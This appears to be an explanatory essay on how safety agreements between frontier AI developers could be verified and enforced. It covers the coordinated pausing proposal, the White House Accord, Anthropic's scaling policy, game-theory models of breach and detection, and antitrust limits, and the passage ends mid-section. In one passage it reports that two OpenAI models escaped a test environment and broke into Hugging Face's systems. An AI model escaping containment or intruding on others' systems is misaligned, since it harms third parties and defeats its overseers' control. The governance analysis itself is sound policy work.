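# Enforcing Safety Agreements Between AI Developers Through Third-Party Verification

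## What developers have promised and what enforcing a promise requires

A safety agreement between AI developers commits two or more companies that build advanced AI systems to the same duties or limits. They might promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, to let outsiders inspect their work, or to hold off training a larger model until they understand the one they have. These agreements cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Few companies build them, and those few compete hard for customers, researchers and computing power. A company that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, so people who worry about the pace of development repeatedly propose agreements. But each company may do best by secretly breaking the agreement while the others keep it.

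A developer agreement is any such set of obligations, whether or not a court would enforce it. A pacing agreement is a developer agreement that limits how fast the parties improve or release their most capable models. Discussions of both tend to conflate public pledges, legally binding contracts, verification and enforcement, which do not always occur together in practice.

A public pledge states what a company intends to do. If the company changes its mind, its reputation suffers and it may lose some staff and customers, but usually nobody can sue it for breaking the pledge. A legally binding contract creates duties that a court, or an arbitrator (a private judge whom the parties choose), can order a party to perform or pay for. But a contract doesn't make breaches visible. Two companies can sign a contract not to train models above some size, and either can then train one in a rented data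 centre without the other finding out. Verification means checking whether a party did what it promised. Inspectors can verify a pledge that no court would enforce, and many contracts go unchecked until someone complains. Enforcement is the broadest of the four, covering both verification and whatever must happen afterwards to penalise a party that broke its promise.

### The five links

Enforcement in this sense requires five things: a clear rule, detection of a breach, usable evidence, an authoritative finding, and a consequence that someone carries out. To see what each involves, suppose several developers agree not to start a training run above a stated size until an outside body has done a safety test.

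A rule is clear enough to enforce when two honest people with the same facts would agree on whether someone had broken it. This rule doesn't yet meet that standard. The parties could set the limit as a total number of arithmetic operations, say 10^27, since engineers usually measure the size of a training run that way. But they would still have to decide whether the old total counts when a company trains a finished model further, and how to treat a company that trains three models just under the limit and combines them. They also have to choose what the outside body tests, because the new model doesn't exist before the run starts. Presumably it tests the previous model or the safeguards around the planned one. The promise also doesn't say that anything has to pass the test.

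The next requirement is detecting violations. A very large training run occupies many chips for weeks or months, draws power, costs money, and is known to a fair number of employees, so an outsider has something to look for. But from outside the building, a forbidden run may look much like a permitted one, or like the ordinary work of answering customers' queries.

Suppose an engineer tells a rival company that the training run has begun. The rival has detected a possible violation but would struggle to confirm it, because the evidence (the run's logs, the chip records, and the internal messages) is on the suspected company's servers. That company can delete the evidence, edit it, or refuse to hand it over on the grounds that it contains trade secrets.

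Even with good evidence, someone has to decide whether a company broke the agreement. The accused company will argue, perhaps correctly, that it carried out two separate runs, each under the limit. Unless the parties have agreed to be bound by the decision of an arbitrator, court or regulator, each company will judge for itself, and one that wants an excuse to start its own large run will find its rival guilty. Someone must also have the power and the will to impose a penalty, such as a payment, an order to stop the run, deletion of the model or loss of access to chips. The penalty must come in time, because a fine imposed two years later would not prevent the model from being trained.

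A breach ends in a consequence only if every link holds. If the rule is perfectly clear and each of the other four links holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, about 66 per cent of breaches end in a consequence (0.9 to the fourth power). If each of the four holds 70 per cent of the time, the figure is 24 per cent, and if any link is missing altogether, it is zero. The 90 and 70 per cent figures are invented and real links would not be independent, but the arithmetic shows why a great improvement in one link can achieve so little.

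### A specimen agreement: coordinated pausing

The promise about training runs is a simplified example. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes something closer to a full agreement. It proposes that whenever a test shows that a developer's model has a sufficiently dangerous ability, all developers should stop the relevant work until someone has understood the problem and dealt with it. The scheme differs from a general moratorium on AI development because a particular test result triggers each pause.

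It has five steps. First, every frontier model goes through dangerous capabilities evaluations, which are structured tests of whether the model can, for example, manipulate people, find weaknesses in software or help develop a biological weapon. Either the developer or an outside organisation can run these tests.

Second, when a model fails, its developer pauses four activities. It stops training and fine-tuning that model and similar ones, and it does not deploy them. It restricts access to similar models it has already released. This is possible only if customers reach those models through the company's own servers, so Alaga and Schuett say participants should not publish frontier models for anyone to download. Finally, the developer holds back related research so that others cannot quickly build the same thing.

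In the third step, the other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models. The developer whose model failed can tell them directly, announce the result publicly, or tell a third party that passes it on. In the fourth step, during the pause, the developer contains the model, for instance by cutting it off from networks, and guards it more closely against theft. It also tries to find out why the model failed, attempts to make it safer, and adds controls such as a staged release. In the fifth step, work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this threshold higher than the one that triggered the pause, so a model might have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests than the one it failed.

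All this leaves open who does the checking and deciding, and the scheme comes in four versions that differ mainly on that point.

| | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Mutual auditor | Legal duty to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Developers, outsiders or both | An outside auditor | One auditor for all parties | An outside auditor |
| Who checks compliance | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | The other developers | The auditor | A regulator |
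| How rivals learn of a failed test | From published results | From the developer | From the auditor | From the regulator |
| Who decides that work may resume | Each developer for itself | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |
| What a breach costs | Reputation | A contractual penalty | Damages under the audit contract | An administrative fine |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest to arrange, but Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other options. Companies would publish test results before release, outsiders would comment on them, and public pressure would push companies to pause, though money and prestige may well be stronger incentives to continue.

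The pausing agreement is a contract in which developers promise one another to commission outside tests, report failures and pause, and accept penalties if they don't. An independent arbitrator, perhaps a panel of experts, settles disputes. On paper this fills the last two links of the chain. The middle is weaker because the developers monitor one another, and it is hard to see how OpenAI would know what Google is training. Alaga and Schuett worry that, because courts in many legal systems usually award money rather than force a party to keep its promise, a developer with a very profitable model could carry on and pay. They suggest penalties large enough, and tied closely enough to revenue, to make that unprofitable. They also doubt that frontier developers would sign such a contract. As a variation, each developer could make its promise to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, as a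 condition of membership.

Under the mutual auditor version, every developer signs with the same outside auditor, which tests all their frontier models, tells the other developers when a model fails, and gives permission to resume. Alaga and Schuett thought this version was close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what was feasible. The same tests and thresholds would apply to every developer, and because the auditor already has access to the models, it could monitor compliance "at least to some extent". However, the auditor can test only the models a developer shows it, and nothing in the basic arrangement would reveal a model trained in secret. A smaller version of this problem can arise even when developers disclose honestly. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, the version outsiders had audited differed from the one the company released.

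A single auditor would also hold great power over companies that could lose billions of dollars in a pause. If developers use several auditors instead, they have to agree on when a failure under one auditor's tests counts for everybody, and a company that has fallen behind might welcome a failure because it stops the leaders. The leaders, in turn, may be tempted to trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back competitors. Alaga and Schuett rely on open evaluations and whistleblowers to limit this.

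The last version replaces the contract with a statute. A regulator investigates, fines, and decides when work may resume, on the auditor's advice. This version offers the best prospect of compliance and is the only one that gives a democratically legitimate body a say in the pause. But it is slow to set up, open to lobbying, and dependent on a government that wants its regulator to be strict. Alaga and Schuett think developers should eventually face a legal duty of this kind and that private arrangements can serve in the meantime.

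Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that the supposed benefits of their proposal rest on plausibility, with no empirical evidence yet. They cite a survey in which 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause when they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this finding only concerns what experts think companies ought to do. The proposal also does not specify how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as "similar" to the one that failed. An arbitrator could not decide a case without the danger threshold, which Alaga and Schuett call one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme and leave to later work.

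### What companies had promised by December 2026

The subject stayed mostly among researchers until the summer of 2026, when it reached the companies themselves. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

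The statement's signatories held that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They were particularly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control the result. The statement requests the means of making promises that others could believe, but it makes no promise itself and does not ask any company to slow down. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted government help because no single company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want a neutral party to confirm that a slowdown is happening and to hold everyone to the same rules at the same time.

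On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower improvement now. By pacing he meant that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that third-party evaluators confirm it; he did not mean that training should halt. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
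2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with due regard to how hard compliance would be to verify.

Anthropic's own commitment is to help with detection, one of the five links. A pacing agreement would come only in the second step. Admitting inspectors before agreeing on a limit makes sense because a company has little reason to accept a limit if it cannot tell whether its rivals respect it. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. He also concedes that some forms of coordination in the second step are legally difficult and need government support. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have since filed antitrust suits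 over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

Britain produced a looser document. King Charles III brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and after further confidential talks the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December. Under the principles, developers should make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", people must stay in control of it, and certain red lines, such as AI that helps make biological weapons or replicates itself on its own, should require international agreement. Sources disagree on whether anyone has signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories and found it unclear whether the principles are binding. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little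 Time To Lose’* (2026), the companies helped draft the principles and reportedly agreed to them, but none formally signed.

The difference matters little, since the principles come with no reporting duty and no enforcement. The launch statement in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has a more ambitious plan. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to ratify in November 2027.

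### The White House Accord, link by link

The most developed text of the year is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed on 29 September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and is about a page long.

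Each company has promised four layers of control. It will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team will make sure the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether it does. An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes what they find. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and announced dates. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the January date to review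 compliance with the Accord.

The Accord is a developer agreement, since six companies accepted the same obligations together. It does not limit how large a model a company trains or how soon it releases one, so it is not a pacing agreement. Of the five links, the Accord supplies part of a rule and some means of detection, but little or nothing for evidence, finding and consequence.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* gives most of the Accord's text, and its main terms are open to interpretation. Controls must be "robust", and models must not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a developer can comply by setting itself a low standard and meeting it. The December dates are much better as rules, because it is easy to establish whether a company has hired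 an external auditor by 31 December. However, the standards that the auditor will apply have not yet been written, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to write them. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement more fully and shows that, for the technical controls, the companies have to produce only "a roadmap and timeline" by the end of December.

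For detection, the Accord provides for the internal team and the external auditor. The external auditor is a real addition, but each company picks its own. The signatories did not set up a common auditor of the kind Alaga and Schuett recommended, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is also no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. How much an auditor can find out will depend on its access and on its independence from the company that pays it, but the Accord mentions independence without elaborating on it.

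The Accord gives a signatory that suspects another of breaking its commitments no right to request evidence. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the audited company's board. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the reports, show them to the government or the other signatories, or keep the underlying records where the company cannot alter them.

The same board committee comes closest to being a judge. It will review compliance with the Accord, but its finding will concern only its own company and bind nobody else. Trump also said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. In October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Crowell & Moring says the Force will coordinate federal policy and report on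 AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Neither announcement gave anyone the authority to rule that a company had broken a promise.

Enforcement also requires a consequence for breaking the promise. The internal team and the board committee must both ensure that the company repairs faults, which is useful but doesn't penalise the company for breaking its promise. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that, legally, it creates no offence or financial penalty and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. The remaining pressure comes from politicians, investors and the public. LaCasse relays a report that the December deadlines are binding, but adds that nobody knows what repercussions, if any, a company will face for missing them.

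## Whether a binding agreement is enough without further arrangements

Suppose the six companies behind the White House Accord went back and signed a real contract, with a limit on the size of training runs and damages for exceeding it. There is a simple argument that this would not be enough to make them keep it:

1. A developer gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it.
2. The others will find it hard to see a breach inside its laboratory.
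3. The penalty will come late, or will be small beside the gain.
4. So the legal force of the agreement will not deter a breach on its own.

The argument that a binding agreement is not enough depends most on whether a company would gain from a breach, because a company with nothing to gain needs no deterring. If it would gain, deterrence can fail when breaches are hard to detect, even if penalties are heavy, or when penalties are light, even if everyone sees the breach. Gain, visibility and penalties are all matters of degree, so the argument may hold for a promise not to train a model in secret but fail for a promise to publish a report by a certain date.

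### What a developer gains by a breach

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a safety promise, citing its competitors. The promise came from the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework published in 2023 that set out the safeguards needed at each level of model capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Its rivals had made similar promises. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes such promises as "if-then commitments": if a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place or delay its work. OpenAI's framework at the time ruled out further development of any model whose risk stayed "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind's commitment was less strict, since the company could respond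 with additional protocols instead of a pause.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

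Some promises to delay remain in an appendix, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument and it cannot yet match them. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. So even a company that sincerely intends to match its rivals' caution would need someone to tell it what they are doing.

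Four months later, in June, Anthropic made a similar offer. *When AI builds itself*, published by the company's research institute, the Anthropic Institute, says that Anthropic expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The offer depends on systems that would let developers around the world check on one another, which do not exist yet. The essay explains that these systems are necessary because the incentive to "defect quietly is enormous", as any developer that continues while the others pause could inherit the lead.

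It is unclear how much this offer is worth, since an expectation is weaker than a promise. Fortune (2026) considered a joint pause unlikely while three of the main developers were preparing to go public. *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse. In November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", although he does want companies to slow down. A rival deciding whether to rely on the June offer would want to know whether the part about pausing still stands.

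Anthropic's statements are reasonably good evidence that developers feel the temptation, though a company that had simply grown tired of an expensive promise would also point to its competitors.

One objection is that concern for reputation already deters developers from breaking an agreement. Amodei believes in a version of this, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. This is an anecdote from someone with an interest in the story, but the mechanism is plausible, and researchers who can choose their employer do have influence. However, it works best for practices that recruits and customers can see, because recruits can't turn down a job over a training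 run they haven't heard of.

The dropped pledge gives some idea of how much a developer loses even when its retreat is visible. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Yet by early June Anthropic was the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion according to Fortune. In November it raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes as the largest share offering in history. Anthropic might have done better still had it kept the pledge, but the loss of reputation evidently did not cripple it.

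A better objection is that companies have slowed down alone. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei has said that it probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by doing so. These sacrifices count against the view that developers will always take whatever advantage they can get. However, each company chose when to delay and for how long, and could end the delay at any time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A company that gives up a few months for its own reasons may not be willing to stay behind a rival for a year because a contract requires it.

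The most interesting objection is that developers may be in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each prefers to comply as long as the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* takes the usual view that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by breaching whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both complied. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a definition from a 2019 paper on cooperation in AI development by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect". That belief can be wrong or can change, and a shared fear of the same catastrophe may be enough to put developers in an assurance game instead.

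Some invented payoffs illustrate the difference. A company receives 4 if both it and its rival comply, 3 if it breaches while the rival complies, 2 if both breach, and 0 if it complies alone. It would rather comply if its rival does, since 4 is more than 3, but it fears complying alone and receiving 0. If q is the probability that the rival complies, the expected payoff is 4q from complying and 3q + 2(1 − q) from breaching, so the company complies only if q is above two thirds.

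In this game a binding contract might well be enough. Signing is a public act, and going back on it has consequences. If signing raises each company's confidence in the other from 50 to 70 per cent, both will comply without any inspectors. This is the best case for relying on legal force alone. But a rumour that the rival has started a secret run could push q back below two thirds, and the accused company could not dispel it without some form of verification. The assurance view therefore implies less need for penalties but roughly the same need for verification.

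It is also hard to know which game the developers are playing. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all of them to pause large training runs for six months, but none did. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow, an explanation that fits either game. He also suggests that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors. Such a developer will see little danger in its own secret training run and a great deal in a rival's, which puts it back in the prisoner's dilemma even though all the developers fear the same thing.

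### Whether anyone would notice

The Anthropic Institute says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that the chips and electricity they use have many other uses. It points out that governments have built verification regimes for difficult technologies before, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but that the infrastructure and trust took decades to build.

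Anthropic's slowdown in November shows how little outsiders can see. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Anyone who steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model in research meant to make the next generation more capable, though safety and security research may go ahead.

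Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. But the prospectus it filed in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The law made the claim more believable without giving anybody the means to check it. A binding pacing agreement would probably have much the same effect, which has some value but falls well short of verification.

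Employees might reveal a secret training run. If 100 people know about it and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. (These figures are invented, and real employees influence one another.) That is a serious obstacle to cheating, at no cost to the other parties. But if only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The number who need to know may be falling, since a training run needs fewer people if AI systems do most of the work. The Anthropic Institute reports that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and the Institute expects companies of 100 people to do the work of far larger ones.

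It also matters who receives a report. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows Anthropic's staff to report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and commits the company not to silence former employees who raise safety concerns. However, the reports go to people inside Anthropic. If a report is true and the risk is material, the company must tell its board and may tell the public. An employee who wants to inform a rival must still go outside these channels.

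Outsiders can also see product releases. A promise not to release a certain kind of model before a certain date needs hardly any verification, because a release that nobody notices earns no money. A limit on training or internal use needs much more, because a company can benefit from a model for months before selling it. According to Axios, the world learned about Mythos in April 2026 because Anthropic chose to reveal it, and the company had been holding the model back since February. The most valuable use of a forbidden model may be to help build its successor, which requires no release.

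Outsiders would thus discover only some breaches, many of them after a delay. The longest delay an agreement can tolerate can be calculated.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

In 1980 the economist Lester Telser set out a theory of self-enforcing agreements, which the parties keep without a court or other outsider forcing them to. If one party cheats, the other can only stop dealing with it. Each party keeps the agreement as long as the future value of continuing exceeds what it could gain by cheating now. Business relationships often work like this, and the frontier developers look like good candidates for such agreements because they are few and expect to compete for years.

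In an agreement between two developers, each receives c in every period in which both comply. A developer that breaches receives a larger amount, d, in each period until the other finds out. The agreement then collapses, and the breaching developer receives only p, which is less than c, in every later period. The number of periods before discovery is L. The value today of one unit received next period is δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for a patient developer.

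Complying for ever is worth c/(1 − δ). Breaching gives d for L periods and p from then on, which is worth

[d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L]/(1 − δ).

Compliance pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ^L ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The left side shrinks as the delay grows, so every agreement of this kind has a longest delay at which complying is still the better choice. If c = 3, d = 5, p = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, complying is better if discovery takes six periods but not if it takes seven. If a breach is worth 10 per period instead of 5, the right side rises to 7/9, about 0.78, and the longest delay falls to two periods. The table varies the assumptions further, with c fixed at 3. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

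| What changes | d | p | δ | Longest delay at which compliance pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 periods |
| Larger gain from breach | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 periods |
| Larger gain, with heavy damages after discovery | 10 | −5 | 0.9 | 7 periods |
| The cheat keeps part of its lead | 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 3 periods |
| The cheat keeps enough lead to do as well as before | 5 | 3 | 0.9 | None |
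| The race may end at any time | 5 | 1 | 0.81 | 3 periods |

If a period is three months, the agreement could work with a detection delay of up to a year and a half (six periods) with the starting numbers, but only half a year (two periods) with the larger gain. If a forbidden training run took three months and was followed by four months of internal use, and the product release were the only clue, the violation would be detected after seven months at the earliest. That would be soon enough with the starting numbers but too late with the larger gain.

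Legal enforcement affects this calculation through p. If a court makes the cheater pay damages that leave it losing 5 in every period after discovery, the tolerable detection delay for the larger gain rises from two periods to seven. A binding contract can therefore do a considerable amount to make up for slow detection, provided the court actually imposes the damages.

A decisive technical lead harms the agreement much more than a merely larger gain does. The calculation assumes that the other developer can punish the cheat by going back to open competition. If the cheat has used its hidden months to build a model that its rivals can't catch, competition no longer hurts it much, so p rises. When p goes from 1 to 2, the tolerable delay halves. Once p reaches c, the right side of the condition is 1 or more, and no δ below 1 satisfies it for any delay, so even a very patient company would breach.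 In that case, the others need to discover the breach before the lead becomes secure, because discovering it even one period too late is no better than never discovering it.

The parties also have less to lose by breaking the agreement if one of them might gain a decisive lead. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in each period that someone wins the race permanently and the payoffs stop. The effective δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the tolerable delay falls from six periods to three. In Telser's analysis, if both parties know which period will be the last, neither has a reason to comply in it, so neither has a reason to comply in the one before, and so on back to the start. The developers who most want a pacing agreement are those who expect AI systems to begin designing their own successors within a few years, and they may be fairly close to that situation.

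The model is simple, with two parties and a fixed delay, and the other developer never makes a mistake. If the model included false alarms, even an honest agreement could collapse. Most such complications would make the agreement harder to sustain, and I don't see how any of them would protect it against a decisive lead.

### How large the penalty must be

The damages in the repeated game arrive with certainty once the other party finds the breach. In reality any link in the chain of enforcement can fail first. Suppose that the chance that someone detects a breach is 0.8, that the evidence is still intact in 0.9 of those cases, that an arbitrator or court then finds a breach in 0.8 of them, and that somebody actually imposes the penalty in half of the cases that get that far. The chance that a breach leads to a penalty is the product of the four:

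0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.288.

If the company cares only about average outcomes and keeps whatever it gained, the penalty must be more than 1/0.288 times the gain, or about 3.5 times, to deter a breach. These probabilities are also invented, and serve only to show which improvement would help most. Perfect detection would raise the product to 0.36 and lower the necessary penalty to 2.8 times the gain. Raising the chance that someone imposes the penalty from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower it to 1.9 times. In this example, making a penalty for a proven breach more likely therefore helps more than perfect detection. But if the chance of detection were only 0.1, improving detection would easily be the most useful change.

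Delay raises the penalty needed to deter a breach. If the penalty comes three years after the breach, and the company values a dollar a year from now at 90 cents today, the penalty must be about 4.8 times the gain.

If the gain from a breach is moderate, the parties can make up for weaknesses elsewhere in the agreement by setting a large enough penalty. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a breach raised the value of a $965 billion company by a tenth, the penalty would have to be about $335 billion. If the gain were much above 40 per cent, the necessary penalty would exceed the company's entire value, including the gain. Requiring companies to deposit money in advance would make the penalty easier to collect but wouldn't remove this limit. Courts in England and the United States also generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it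 protects, so a clause that demanded three and a half times the gain from the breach might not survive a legal challenge.

For many promises, these concerns don't matter. The White House Accord's promise to hire an external auditor by a fixed date is easy to check, and a company that broke it would save only a little money and trouble. A contract with a modest penalty would very probably be enough to secure that promise. The same is true of promises to publish test results or to hold back a release until a given date. The argument that a contract is not enough is strongest for promises about what a company does inside its own buildings with its most valuable models, and pacing agreements consist largely of such promises.

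Amodei seems to take a similar view of legal force. UA.News reports him as saying that only a law can make compliance widespread and that liability for harm is not enough by itself. His proposed law would also not rely on fines alone. According to Mynavi News, companies would have to accept outside testing and audits, admit embedded evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the authorities could stop the training or use of models that fell short. A statute has a large advantage over a contract because it binds companies that would never have signed one. But it doesn't make it easier to see what those companies do, so the proposal includes evaluators.

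### A model of voluntary commitments with sanctions

So far, the only question has been whether parties comply with an agreement they have already signed. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) studied a model in which developers also choose whether to commit.

Two developers race through about 100 rounds of work towards a breakthrough worth 10,000 units. In each round they also share 4 units of market income. A developer that works safely pays 1 unit per round and moves at speed 1. One that works unsafely pays nothing and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the main results, so it takes more of the income and reaches the breakthrough first. But it risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has won.

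Without any agreement, what developers do depends on the size of that risk. At speed 1.5, the paper's formulas put the boundaries at about 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, both developers work unsafely, which is also better for them together. Above 78 per cent, they work safely of their own accord. The dilemma arises between the two boundaries, where both would do better if they worked safely but unsafe work spreads anyway.

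Han and colleagues then let the developers commit to safety before the race, with the commitment taking effect only if both agree. Each developer follows one of five strategies. It can commit, keep its word and punish a partner that cheats; commit and keep its word but leave punishing to others; commit and cheat; refuse to commit and openly work unsafely; or work safely without committing. Developers that keep their word work safely only if the other side also commits. Punishment slows the cheat, and it also slows the developer that punishes unless an outside institution does the punishing. The researchers modelled a population of 100 developers in which successful strategies spread by imitation, and calculated how much of the time each strategy would prevail.

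When the risk was low, developers that openly refused to commit prevailed. Han and colleagues count this as a success, because punishing all unsafe work in those conditions held back innovation that was worth the risk. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that committed, complied and punished did best, and there was less unsafe work than under punishment without voluntary commitments. Safety improved most when punishment slowed the punisher by 0.3 and the cheat by 1.0. When it slowed both by 1.0, some developers that signed and then cheated survived in the population. Punishment by an outside institution produced much the same pattern, with weaker results in the dilemma zone when the sanction was 0.5 instead of 1.0. Han and colleagues conclude that voluntary commitments need enforcement, by the other party or by an institution, to work.

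This result supports the argument that a promise needs a real consequence, and suggests that developers may accept one voluntarily. However, it comes from a model with some optimistic assumptions. For example, a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's own winnings but harms nobody else. If the payoffs included harm to the public, open racing would count as a good outcome over a smaller range of conditions.

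The payoffs assume that every breach is noticed. A developer that punishes reacts to what its partner did in the previous round, so a breach stays hidden for one round in a hundred. Suppose an institution's sanction of 1.0 reached the cheat only half the time. On average it would slow the cheat by 0.5, from 1.5 to 1.0, which is the speed of an honest developer, and the cheat would still save the cost of safety. This is a rough adjustment, but the paper's runs with a sanction of 0.5 are consistent with it. Han and colleagues remark that legal contracts can be used to ensure compliance with safety agreements, which is true in their model because the punisher always knows about the breach.

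## Whether competition law lets rival developers bind each other

A contract between rival developers can secure compliance only if a court will enforce it, and American courts will not enforce a promise that breaks competition (antitrust) law. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a company sued for breaking a promise may defend itself by showing that the promise was illegal under the antitrust statutes. A developer whose rivals sued it for damages for breaking a pacing agreement could therefore argue that the agreement was unlawful from the start, and it would have a good chance of winning under some designs of the agreement.

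### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would outlaw ordinary business. A seller who promises goods to one customer, for example, can no longer sell them to another. A plaintiff has to show that separate businesses made an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

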